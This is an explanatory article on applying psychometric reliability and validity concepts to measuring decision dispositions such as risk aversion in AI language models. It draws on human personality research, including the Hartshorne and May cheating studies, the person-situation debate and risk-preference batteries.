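# Reliability and validity in measuring the decision dispositions of AI models

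## What is being measured, and what reliability and validity require

A decision disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way across a stated range of decisions. For example, a risk-averse person gives up some money on average in exchange for certainty. Researchers now ascribe such dispositions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They report that a model avoids risk, cooperates with copies of itself, or follows one theory of rational choice rather than another. These claims would be useful if true, because people increasingly let models spend money and make decisions on their behalf. Testing the claims requires measurement, and psychologists have measured dispositions in people for about a century. Their methods, known as psychometrics, rely on the concepts of reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a score is free from random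 error. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score.

### Four readings of "this model is risk averse"

Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between $50 for certain and a coin flip that pays $110 or nothing. The coin flip is worth $55 on average, but the model takes the $50.

The researcher knows only that the model gave this answer once. Language models generate text by drawing each token (a fragment of text) from a probability distribution, so a second run of the same prompt may end in the other choice. If the researcher runs the prompt 100 times, each in a fresh conversation, and the model takes the sure $50 in 70 of them, the researcher can describe the distribution of choices: on this prompt, the model takes the $50 with a probability of about 0.7, give or take nine percentage points.

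Choices on a single prompt don't establish a pattern, because the model may favour whichever option comes first or may have seen the puzzle in its training data. The researcher has to vary the amounts, odds, wording and order, and find that the model's choices tend towards certainty throughout. Most people also take "risk averse" to mean that the model will be cautious in decisions nobody has given it yet, such as how much insurance to buy for a user, and researchers can test this only with new decisions.

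The term "disposition" properly applies to the stronger readings. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the source of much of the modern vocabulary, describes a psychological attribute by stating that people who have it will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability. This leaves open how many situations X covers, which personality psychologists argued over for decades. The definition above requires a stated range for this reason.

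### Who takes the test

Identifying the subject of a test takes more care with language models than with people. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the weights, but these make no choices until someone runs them with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's first message), a reasoning budget (a limit on how much reasoning the model may write before it answers), sampling settings, and perhaps tools such as a calculator. The best-known sampling setting is temperature. At a high temperature, the model draws more evenly from the candidate tokens. As the temperature falls, it picks the most probable token more often, and at 0 it always does. A model version together with its system prompt, tools, sampling settings and reasoning budget is a model configuration, and any test score belongs to a configuration.

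*From Prompts to Constructs*, by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027; preprint 2025), cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores held steady for about four months, across two versions, but changed when prompts assigned the model a character. Whether the scores look stable depends on which part of the configuration the researcher holds fixed. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026; preprint 2025) adds that a product name is a poor way to identify the model being studied, because providers update models without notice. For example, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed quite differently on several benchmarks.

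How much of the model's configuration a study must vary depends on its claim. A bank that deploys one configuration needs evidence about that configuration. Anyone who attributes the disposition to the model's weights has to show it under many system prompts.

Researchers also differ in what they compare. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) contrasts two traditions in psychology. Correlational researchers test many people and study how they differ. Experimenters vary the conditions and look for effects that people share, so differences between people make those effects harder to detect. A task can suit one tradition and fail the other. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they slow down when the word is the name of another colour. This slowing appears dependably even in small samples, but its size varies little from person to person.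 *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that this small variation helps an experimenter find the effect but limits how well the task can distinguish one person from another. Similarly, even if every model on the market preferred the $50, the test could still be useless for identifying the most risk-averse model.

The sample also differs, since a study of one configuration samples prompts and runs, while a study that ranks models or correlates two measures across them samples models. In the second kind of study, a thousand answers from one model count as a single subject. Lin lists treating them as a thousand participants among the standard threats to statistical conclusions, because it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. According to the workflow paper's rough figures, statistical methods that group answers by model need about 20 models for stable estimates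 of variance. With fewer than five, Lin would treat the results only as a description of those models.

### Reliability

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. "True" has a narrow sense here: T is the average score that the subject would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. If a model always picks the first option, and the test always lists the safe option first, the model's true score on that test is very cautious. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores. The variances then add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that is true variance:

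reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

In an invented example, thirty models from different companies take a test of risk aversion. Their true scores have a variance of 160 and the errors a variance of 40, so reliability is 160/200, or 0.8. Models from just one company resemble each other more, and their true scores have a variance of only 40. The errors are as large as before, so reliability drops to 40/80, or 0.5. Reliability therefore depends on the group tested, and a good figure from a diverse set of models does not carry over to a set of very similar ones. The ratio is meaningless for a single configuration, because there are no other subjects to compare it with, so the size of the error matters instead. Lin suggests running the whole test 5 to 100 times, each in a separate session, or continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough, for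 instance within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between scores. What they choose to repeat decides which errors they catch.

Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated administrations of the same test to the same subjects. Mood, fatigue and memory of the first session reduce it in people, while random sampling, tiny rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates reduce it in models. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a test that differ only in details that should not matter. This is often the harder standard for models to meet, and a test can have excellent test-retest reliability but poor parallel-forms reliability. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed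 many of the models' preferences.

Internal consistency is agreement among the items within one test. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which for a test of k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items rise and fall together across subjects, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha also rises with the number of items. When items have equal variance, ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and forty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 give 0.82. Lin generally prefers a related index, McDonald's omega, because alpha assumes that every item reflects the disposition equally strongly.

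A language model's answers can also show high internal consistency because it gave them all in one conversation. Its earlier answers are part of the text from which it produces the next one, so a chance first answer can make later answers agree with it. Using a separate conversation for each item removes this influence. But according to Cronbach and Meehl, high internal consistency can lower validity, and it supports an interpretation only if the theory of the trait says that the items should go together.

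An ordinary correlation is unaffected when every score rises by the same amount, but one version of the intraclass correlation falls. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in March, and 40, 60 and 80 in September. The correlation between the two sessions is a perfect 1, because the models have kept their order and spacing. Psychologists call it rank-order stability when subjects keep their order on a measure, even if all their scores change. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between subjects. The version that requires absolute agreement counts the general rise as error, and here it is 0.67. A claim that model B is more cautious than model A would still hold in September, but a claim that model A takes the sure amount 20% of the time would not.

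### Validity

Cronbach and Meehl distinguish four kinds of validity. Predictive validity is a test's correlation with an outcome measured later, and concurrent validity is its correlation with an outcome measured at about the same time. Both are forms of criterion validity. Content validity means that the test's items are a fair sample of the domain. Construct validity applies when a tester interprets the score as a measure of an attribute that has no accepted criterion.

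Their example of the difference is an employer who uses a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, only whether the test predicts good work, and a correlation is enough to show that. A company could likewise use gambles to predict how a model will handle refunds, without mentioning risk aversion. Once someone claims that the test measures risk aversion, rival explanations of the results become relevant, and a single correlation cannot rule them out.

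Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. To help distinguish the two, Cronbach and Meehl add further findings. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and psychiatric groups' scores fall in the order that a theory of anxiety would predict. The test hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. The near-zero correlations are as important here as the large ones. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected relations a nomological network, and in their view evidence of this kind can justify adopting a construct but never prove it correct.

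For a model's risk aversion, the network would include choosing sure amounts over gambles, buying insurance and preferring to spread investments. It should not include skill at arithmetic, because a model that cannot work out that the coin flip is worth $55 may take the $50 for reasons unrelated to its attitude to risk. The wording of the prompt creates a related problem. Lin notes that a model may respond to a vaguely worded gamble by calculating its expected value when the researcher wanted its preference, while a prompt that specifies the task too tightly measures how well the model follows instructions.

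Another of Cronbach and Meehl's checks is to give people the same test twice, once with instructions to tell the truth and once with instructions to impress an employer. If the scores differ widely, a single score can represent a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. A researcher can easily adapt this check to a model by repeating the test with a system prompt that casts the model as a daring trader. Stability supports an interpretation only where the theory predicts stability, so a large difference in scores would weaken a claim about the weights but not a claim about the model under its default prompt.

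Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. They place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Validity in this sense is called convergent validity. A good test should also have discriminant validity, which is low agreement with measures of different things. Checking both kinds of validity requires at least two traits and two methods, because every score reflects the method as well as the trait.

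The table below uses invented data to do this for 100 model configurations. For both risk aversion and cooperation, each configuration answers questions about itself (a stated measure) and makes choices in tasks (a behavioural measure). The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | Risk aversion, stated | Cooperation, stated | Risk aversion, behavioural | Cooperation, behavioural |
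|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, stated | (0.85) | | | |
| Cooperation, stated | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Risk aversion, behavioural | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| Cooperation, behavioural | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske ask first whether the same trait correlates with itself across methods. It does, at 0.30 for risk aversion and 0.35 for cooperation. With 100 independent configurations, 0.30 is clearly above zero; with 20, nobody could tell. These two values should also exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method, here 0.15 and 0.20, and they do. A stiffer requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The behavioural scores pass, since 0.25 is lower than both. The stated scores fail badly: what a model says about its attitude to risk correlates 0.60 with what it says about cooperation and only 0.30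 with its own risky choices. The likely culprit is method variance, perhaps a general habit of self-description as sensible and kind. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have seen two scales with reliabilities of 0.80 and above and no sign of trouble. (Campbell and Fiske also want the pattern of correlations among traits to repeat from method to method, which takes at least three traits to check.)

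Real data often look like this, or worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint figures from a 1934 study of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another. Their ratings of each trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16 with a word-association test for the same trait.

### How unreliable measures hide a correlation

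A low correlation between a stated and a behavioural measure can mean that the two tap different things. It can also mean that one or both are noisy. Attenuation is the lowering of an observed correlation by unreliable measurement, and its size follows from classical test theory:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 and a gambling task with a reliability of 0.5 have a true correlation of 0.6, the expected observed correlation is about 0.38, which is 0.6 multiplied by 0.632, the square root of 0.8 × 0.5. Squaring the correlations gives a shared variance of 14% instead of the true 36%. The formula also sets a ceiling, as Lin points out. A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above about 0.63 with anything, even a perfectly measured criterion.

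Measurement error also makes differences between groups look smaller, though *Clarifying the reliability paradox* says researchers have sometimes denied this. Error widens the spread of scores within each group, so a true gap of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.35 when reliability is 0.5.

Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. In the invented table, 0.30 divided by √(0.85 × 0.70) is 0.39, so noise explains only a little of the gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their choices. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and they won't be if the model fills in the questionnaire and plays the gambles in the same conversation. The correction also depends on which type of reliability is used. Test-retest reliability doesn't account for error from wording, so with prompt-sensitive models it will usually correct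 too little.

### Temperature 0, and what Lin recommends for models

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce their results. This is sensible for a text classifier but works poorly for measuring a disposition. Suppose a model gives the $50 a probability of 51% and the coin flip 49%. At temperature 0 it takes the $50 in every run, as would a model with a 99% preference for it. Test-retest agreement is perfect for both models, but the results don't distinguish near-indifference from a strong preference. If a small change of wording then lowers the first model's probability of taking the $50 to 49%, it takes the coin flip every time, and a shift of two percentage points looks like a complete reversal.

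Lin adds that the most repeatable setting may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model. The workflow paper also notes that outputs at temperature 0 can still vary because of rounding in the computation, changes to the provider's infrastructure and silent updates. Lin ranks the updates as the greatest threat to replication.

Under the workflow, researchers therefore need three kinds of reliability evidence before ascribing a psychological property to a model: repeated runs under identical settings, runs with equivalent wordings, and runs across different sampling settings. If they plan to reuse the test, the third kind must also include runs across model versions. Classical psychometrics has no counterpart to this third kind. Repeating a test at temperature 0 provides at most the first kind.

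Even all three would not establish validity, because reliability checks don't detect errors that always point the same way. Lin gives the example of a model that reliably scores as risk averse but may be reproducing the statistical centre of its training data "rather than instantiating a psychological disposition". That standard is stricter than it needs to be for decisions. A tendency to choose caution that comes from the training text is still a decision disposition in the sense used here if it predicts what the model does in new tasks. The more serious threat to validity is that the tendency may depend on familiar wording. Lin reports that orderly results on well-known questionnaires can disappear when prompts depart from the phrasing common in training data. Testing with new items and new kinds of task can reveal this dependence.

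Few studies have collected both kinds of evidence. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) criticizes the earlier literature for this, and compares test scores with each other and with what models do in realistic tasks.

Lin also advises researchers to keep the exact model version, settings, dates, full prompts and raw outputs, and to name a score after the behaviour it records unless they have evidence that it measures something broader. In the gambling example, a careful report would state that a given version, under its default system prompt and at stated settings, took the sure amount in about 70% of runs across a described set of gambles, and how much that rate varied between wordings. The result would still hold for that version after the provider released a new one, but the new version would have to be tested from scratch.

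## Honesty in schoolchildren and the dispute over traits and situations

Personality psychologists have argued for about a century over how many situations a disposition covers. Much of the argument goes back to a 1920s study of cheating in American schools by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. They wanted to know whether some children are generally honest and others dishonest, or whether a child who copies in an arithmetic test may be truthful everywhere else. They gave about 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and reported the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the first part of their *Studies in the Nature of Character*.

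### Tests of deceit

Each test let children gain something by deceit while believing that nobody would find out. In one, pupils took an ordinary school test. The researchers secretly copied the papers, then returned the originals with an answer key for the pupils to mark themselves. Comparing the originals with the copies revealed any altered answers. In another test, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut. The researchers knew how well people could do this without looking, so a much better score meant that the child had peeped. Children also reported their own scores in athletic contests, took tests home, played party games in which they could peep, and handled boxes in which the researchers had left coins. A questionnaire later asked whether they had cheated, so those who had could also lie about it.

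*The Child Who Cheats* (Dawson, 1985) reports Hartshorne and May's finding that only 6% of children never cheated. Supervision made a large difference. In a talk reported by *Time* magazine, May described tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. About 3% cheated even while teachers watched closely, and the cheats took advantage when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

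These percentages show that a situation can change how much children cheat, but not whether children who cheat more than others in one situation also do so in the rest. That would be cross-situational consistency, the agreement between a subject's behaviour in one kind of situation and in others where the same disposition should show.

Hartshorne and May used correlations to measure how consistently children behaved. Two tests of the same kind of cheating agreed fairly well, but agreement fell as the tests became less alike, and the average correlation between different kinds of dishonesty was about 0.23. They concluded that honesty is not a single trait and that a child learns to be honest or deceitful in particular situations, with most children deceiving in some and not in others. Their colleague Maller was less sure. He applied a test by the statistician Charles Spearman for whether one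 common factor could account for a table of correlations, and found signs of such a factor in the Inquiry's measures of character.

Studies of other behaviour gave similar results. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see how extraverted they were. Newcomb kept daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time each boy talked at table or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

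### Mischel's challenge and the figure of 0.3

Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He used the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation between a trait score from a questionnaire and behaviour that the researcher recorded by some other method, and he put it between 0.20 and 0.30. This is the book's best-known number, though people often quote it less precisely, as a correlation of about 0.3 between personality and behaviour. A correlation of 0.3 means that the questionnaire accounts for 9% of the variance in the behaviour. Mischel combined this correlation with separate evidence, including Hartshorne and May's, that behaviour in one situation correlates weakly with behaviour in another.

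The questionnaire correlation measures convergent validity between a stated and a behavioural measure, so it would be low if people behaved consistently but described themselves badly. Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 compares one measure of behaviour with another, so poor self-knowledge cannot explain it.

Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field. Mischel says he was challenging the assumption that a disposition shows directly in behaviour, so that a more conscientious person acts more conscientiously than other people in every kind of situation. He saw no theoretical reason to expect this, because situations mean different things to the same person, and people who respond to the differences often do better than people who ignore them. A child might sensibly be aggressive towards a bully and obedient towards a teacher. The book nevertheless set off a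 long argument in the 1970s and early 1980s, which Mischel later called futile, about whether the person or the situation accounts for more of the variance in behaviour.

### Averages, profiles and distributions

Seymour Epstein gave the most influential defence of traits in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). He argued that critics had compared single acts, each about as informative as one exam question. He had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. Records from two different days usually correlated weakly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or above. Averaging cancels out chance variations around each person's usual level but preserves any differences between people in that level.

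The effect follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had known since the early twentieth century. If single measurements correlate with one another at r on average, the average of k of them has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With Hartshorne and May's average correlation of 0.23, a battery of ten different tests of honesty would have a reliability of about 0.75. Even Newcomb's 0.14 gives a reliability of 0.77 for an average over 21 situations. If his figure is right, a boy's overall extraversion in one large set of camp situations would predict his overall extraversion in another quite well. Averaging can't create a disposition, since a correlation of zero stays at zero however many situations are averaged, but both studies found average correlations above zero.

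Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the researcher averages. Several days in a student's life include new situations but also repeat many, and repeated observations of the same situation don't show how a person behaves elsewhere. At Carleton College, Mischel and Philip Peake measured consistency over time separately from consistency across situations. They asked undergraduates which situations and acts were relevant to conscientiousness there, then observed 63 students in classrooms, dormitories, the library and other places. The students' behaviour was fairly stable over time within one type of situation but varied greatly between types. To estimate a student's general conscientiousness, a researcher therefore has to average over types of situation.

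Averages can also hide stable differences between people. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) compare average behaviour to climate. It's useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would not learn what produces the weather or how to forecast it for a given day. Mischel and Shoda proposed that much of the variation Epstein averaged away is characteristic of the person. One child may be aggressive towards weaker children and friendly to powerful ones, while another does the reverse. Both could have the same average level of aggression, yet anyone who knew them could predict how their behaviour would differ. A stable pattern like this is called an if-then profile.

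They tested the idea at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, many of whom had problems with aggression and self-control. Researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded responses to five kinds of event:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- another child made friendly contact;
- an adult praised the child;
- an adult warned the child;
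- an adult punished the child with time out of the group's activity.

The researchers converted the scores to show how far each child was above or below the group's usual level in each situation, which removed the effects that situations had on everyone. They then divided the observations into two non-overlapping sets and correlated each child's profile in one set with their profile in the other. If the children's scores reflected only a general disposition and random error, these correlations should have averaged zero, because the overall height of a profile doesn't affect a correlation. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning but less so than average when another child approached in a friendly way, and this child's two profiles correlated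 at 0.89.

The results show that, at least for these children, not all variation between situations is noise. But not every profile was dependable. A mean of 0.19 is small, and when Mischel and Shoda looked only at the three unpleasant situations, the profiles for whining and prosocial talk were no longer significantly stable. The profiles for verbal aggression remained stable, at 0.48, even though the three situations were more alike.

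A reanalysis of the Carleton data suggests that people who call themselves consistent may be reporting a stable if-then profile rather than similar behavior across situations. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than other students. But their if-then profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who saw themselves as inconsistent had almost no stability.

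William Fleeson combined the two positions in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). For a few weeks, his participants carried handheld devices and rated several times a day how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious, among other traits, they were being at that moment. Each person's ratings varied widely, so people who were introverted on average still acted extraverted fairly often. Yet a person's average in one part of the study closely matched their average in another. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with a centre and a spread that are both characteristic of the person. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), he concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict momentary behaviour poorly but predict how a person typically acts over a long period very well.

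### Splitting the variance of a choice

These findings fit together once the variance of a choice has separate parts for the disposition, the disposition's dependence on the situation, and error. The score of one subject on one occasion is

score = situation's average + disposition + disposition-by-situation + error

The situation's average includes effects such as a watching teacher, who makes every child cheat less. It is the same for all subjects, so it drops out of correlations between them. The disposition term is how far a subject differs from the others on average across the whole range of situations. The disposition-by-situation term is the subject's additional difference in a given situation, and these differences make up the subject's if-then profile. Error is whatever changes from one run to the next.

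Suppose many model configurations choose between safe and risky options in many situations, and the differences between them within any one situation have a variance of 1. The disposition accounts for 0.2 of it, disposition-by-situation for 0.5 and error for 0.3. (The shares are invented.)

If each configuration makes one choice in a situation and later repeats it, both scores contain the disposition and the same disposition-by-situation term, so the test-retest correlation is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. Averaging 100 runs divides the error variance by 100, which leaves 0.003. The correlation between two such averages is then

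(0.2 + 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.003) = 0.996

This looks like a nearly perfect measurement. But scores from a different situation share only the disposition, and the correlation between 100-run averages from two situations is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.003) = 0.28

With one run in each situation, it would have been 0.20. Even infinitely many runs would raise it only to 0.29, because repetition removes error but not the variation due to the situation.

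Using more situations does reduce that share. If the researcher averages over ten situations, again with 100 runs in each, the disposition-by-situation variance falls to 0.05 and the error to 0.0003. The reliability of the mean, which is its expected correlation with a mean over ten other situations from the same range, is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.0003) = 0.80

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same figure. With r at 0.284 (the 0.28 above, before rounding) and k at 10, the result is 2.84 / 3.56, or 0.80. The two calculations must agree because both leave the disposition's variance unchanged and divide all other variance by the number of situations.

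With a fixed budget of 100 runs per configuration, the way the researcher spreads them matters a great deal:

| Situations | Runs in each | Reliability as a measure of the general disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 |

Even one run in each of ten situations would give 0.71, far better than 100 runs in one situation. The calculation assumes the situations are a random sample of the range the claim covers. Ten rewordings of one gamble would not have the same effect, because a configuration's peculiar response to that gamble would carry over from one wording to the next.

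A reliable average still predicts single choices only moderately. In the example, the average over ten situations correlates 0.40 with one choice in a new situation, and even a perfect measure of the disposition would correlate only 0.45, the square root of 0.2. A company that lets a model make thousands of small purchases can rely on the average. If the model will make one very large purchase, the company would learn more by testing it in situations that closely resemble that decision.

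The same example counters Hartshorne and May's stronger conclusion. Single choices in different situations correlate at only 0.20, slightly less than their 0.23, even though the example gives every configuration a general disposition, which a mean over ten situations measures well. Low correlations between single acts are therefore compatible with a general disposition, though they do show that one act is weak evidence about it. Researchers can also predict the disposition-by-situation term if they measure it. If a configuration made single choices in the same situations again, its new profile of choices would correlate with the first at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

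The choice of situations matters just as much when a researcher studies only one configuration, even though there are no correlations to calculate. Suppose the rate at which a model takes the safe option varies between gambles with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate of its average rate from one gamble will have a standard error of at least 20 points, however often the researcher repeats that gamble. With ten gambles the standard error falls to about 6 points, and with a hundred to 2, ignoring the error from sampling a limited number of runs.

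### What the dispute settled

Personality psychologists now broadly agree on the data. According to Mischel and Shoda, it is widely accepted that people's behaviour in one situation typically has a low but above-zero correlation with their behaviour in another. Mischel also accepts that people differ stably in their average behaviour on virtually any dimension, such as how punctual or sociable they are on the whole.

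Researchers still disagree about what to call a disposition. Those in Epstein's tradition treat a person's average behavior as the trait and the variation around it as a nuisance. For Mischel, the variation is some of the best evidence of what a person wants and expects. Splitting the variance can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that researchers need to observe people in new situations to test the average, and repeatedly in the same situations to test the pattern of variation.

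The sizes of the shares also depend on the people and the range of situations studied, and a study that observes each person only once or twice in each situation can hardly separate the situation's share from error. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, for example, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users who wrote in several communities. They had GPT-4o fill in questionnaires as if it were the posts' author, covering 26 dimensions that included six kinds of risk-taking. Stable differences between users accounted for 26–28% of the variance. The paper attributes the other 72–74% to context, although that figure also includes measurement error.

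Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain so large a share, because the share was almost the same for all 26 dimensions and for two ways of extracting features from the posts. But the two methods' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average, which is almost no convergent validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard. The methods agreed much better on the shape of the whole 26-score profile, at 0.71, though some of that agreement can come from the scales having different typical levels. Much of the supposed effect of context could therefore be error.

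The dispute also left open how to define a situation. Hartshorne and May defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test or a party. Mischel and Shoda object that such labels may miss what matters to the person. Before observing the campers, they asked children and staff to describe individual children and noted the conditions that the descriptions included, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. If researchers use distinctions that mean nothing to the people they study, the resulting profiles will be unstable even when stable ones exist.

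### How far the comparison with models holds

Many studies of language models run one prompt many times and report how closely the answers agree, as in the 100-run case of the worked example. A test-retest correlation of 0.996 would be accurate for that prompt but would be almost no evidence of whether the model's caution extends to other decisions.

Some researchers avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, but situations can still have large effects. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used this method to test an idea from situationism, the view that incidental features of situations explain moral behaviour better than character does. They placed short, morally irrelevant passages before moral choices. The passages were pleasant (such as a description of a picnic), neutral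 (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The choices included 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers presented the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the moral choice in the easy cases by over 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral passages lowered it too, so this model may have been reacting to any extra text rather than to the mood of the passages. In two other datasets, where the models judged other people's behaviour, most of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems now in use. The results are also mostly about the situation's average effect, whereas the disposition-by-situation share depends only on how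 much that effect differs between models.

In some respects, a model is a much better subject for this research than a child. A researcher can reset it between trials, which prevents earlier tests from affecting later ones through memory, fatigue or clues to the experiment's purpose. Hartshorne and May could not give the same child the same temptation a hundred times, but a researcher can run a model through thousands of situations many times each, and so estimate the disposition-by-situation interaction separately from error. The shortage of independent models is still a handicap.

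Human studies take for granted that the subject stays the same across situations, as a child does between the classroom and the playground. With a model, a system prompt can change the subject as well as the situation, and researchers use it for both. Shaw and colleagues put their irrelevant passages in the system prompt as part of the situation for the two datasets about other people's behaviour. In research that simulates human populations, the system prompt often holds a persona, a written profile of the person the model is to imitate, and each persona counts as a separate subject.

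The choice of what counts as a subject changes how the variance is divided. Suppose one set of system prompts casts several models as daring traders and another casts them as careful accountants. If each subject is a configuration, meaning a model plus its system prompt, the gap between traders and accountants is a difference between subjects and increases the share of variance that the disposition explains. If the subjects are the models' weights, the persona is part of the situation. A persona effect that is equal across models then drops out of the correlations, and an uneven one adds to the disposition-by-situation variance. The same answers could therefore show a strong disposition in one analysis and a weak one in the other.

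A persona can also make a model look more consistent than a person would be. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a real person may be formal with colleagues and joke with friends because different situations bring out different identities, while a fixed profile gives the model no information about which identity the person would adopt. In their tests on the Reddit data, models with fixed personas behaved almost identically in every situation, while the real users varied far more. Part of that gap may come from noisy scoring of the real posts. But the result suggests that researchers who describe a character in the system prompt and then find the expected behaviour in many situations should repeat the test without the description, because the consistency may come from the model following the same instruction each time.

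## Risk preference in people: questionnaires against gambling tasks

Researchers have measured risk preference, a person's appetite for risk, more thoroughly than any other human decision disposition. Psychologists mostly ask people how willing they are to take risks. Many economists distrust the answers, because people face no consequences for answering inaccurately, and prefer to watch people choose between gambles for real money. Epidemiologists count risky activities, such as cigarettes smoked per day. Researchers have often treated these measures as interchangeable. If they are, they should all rank people in much the same order, and people who call themselves daring should also gamble more in the laboratory.

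### A day of tests in Basel and Berlin

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a full day in a laboratory. Of the 39 measures, 22 were stated measures from questionnaires, which covered willingness to take risks both in general and in specific situations, such as white-water rafting at high water. Another eight were frequency measures, in which people reported how much they smoked, drank, gambled or took other risks in real life. These also rely on self-report, but they concern particular acts.

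The remaining nine were behavioural measures from eight tasks, most of which affected participants' pay. In the balloon task, each click inflates an on-screen balloon and earns a point, but the player loses all the balloon's points if it bursts. In the Columbia Card Task, players turn over cards that add to their winnings until they stop or hit a loss card. In several other tasks, participants simply chose between lotteries.

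After removing the influence of age, sex and study centre, Frey and colleagues found that questionnaire scores correlated with one another at 0.20 on average. Behavioural scores correlated at only 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the questionnaires. The researchers also ranked all 1,507 people on every task and averaged each person's ranks. These averages varied hardly more than averages of random ranks would have.

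They then looked for a general factor, a single quantity that partly explains many different scores, as general intelligence does for mental tests. Their model let each score depend on a general factor, on narrower factors such as recreational risk-taking or impulsivity, and on a remainder. They found a general factor, which they called R. It explained a good part of the variance in many questionnaires and frequency measures but almost none in the tasks. R accounted for 61% of the variance that the model explained, but the model explained only 31% of the total, so R accounted for about 19% of all the variance. A stricter version of the model kept 13 measures, none of them behavioural, and explained 53% of their variance.

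Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants repeated the whole battery. The average test-retest correlation was 0.68 for questionnaires, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. For R it was 0.85, which is very good for a personality trait. Combining many scores cancels some of the error, as it did with Epstein's daily records, but Frey and colleagues point out that combining several lottery tasks into a factor added little stability. Since R rests almost entirely on self-reports, its stability shows mainly that people describe their risk-taking much the same way after six months.

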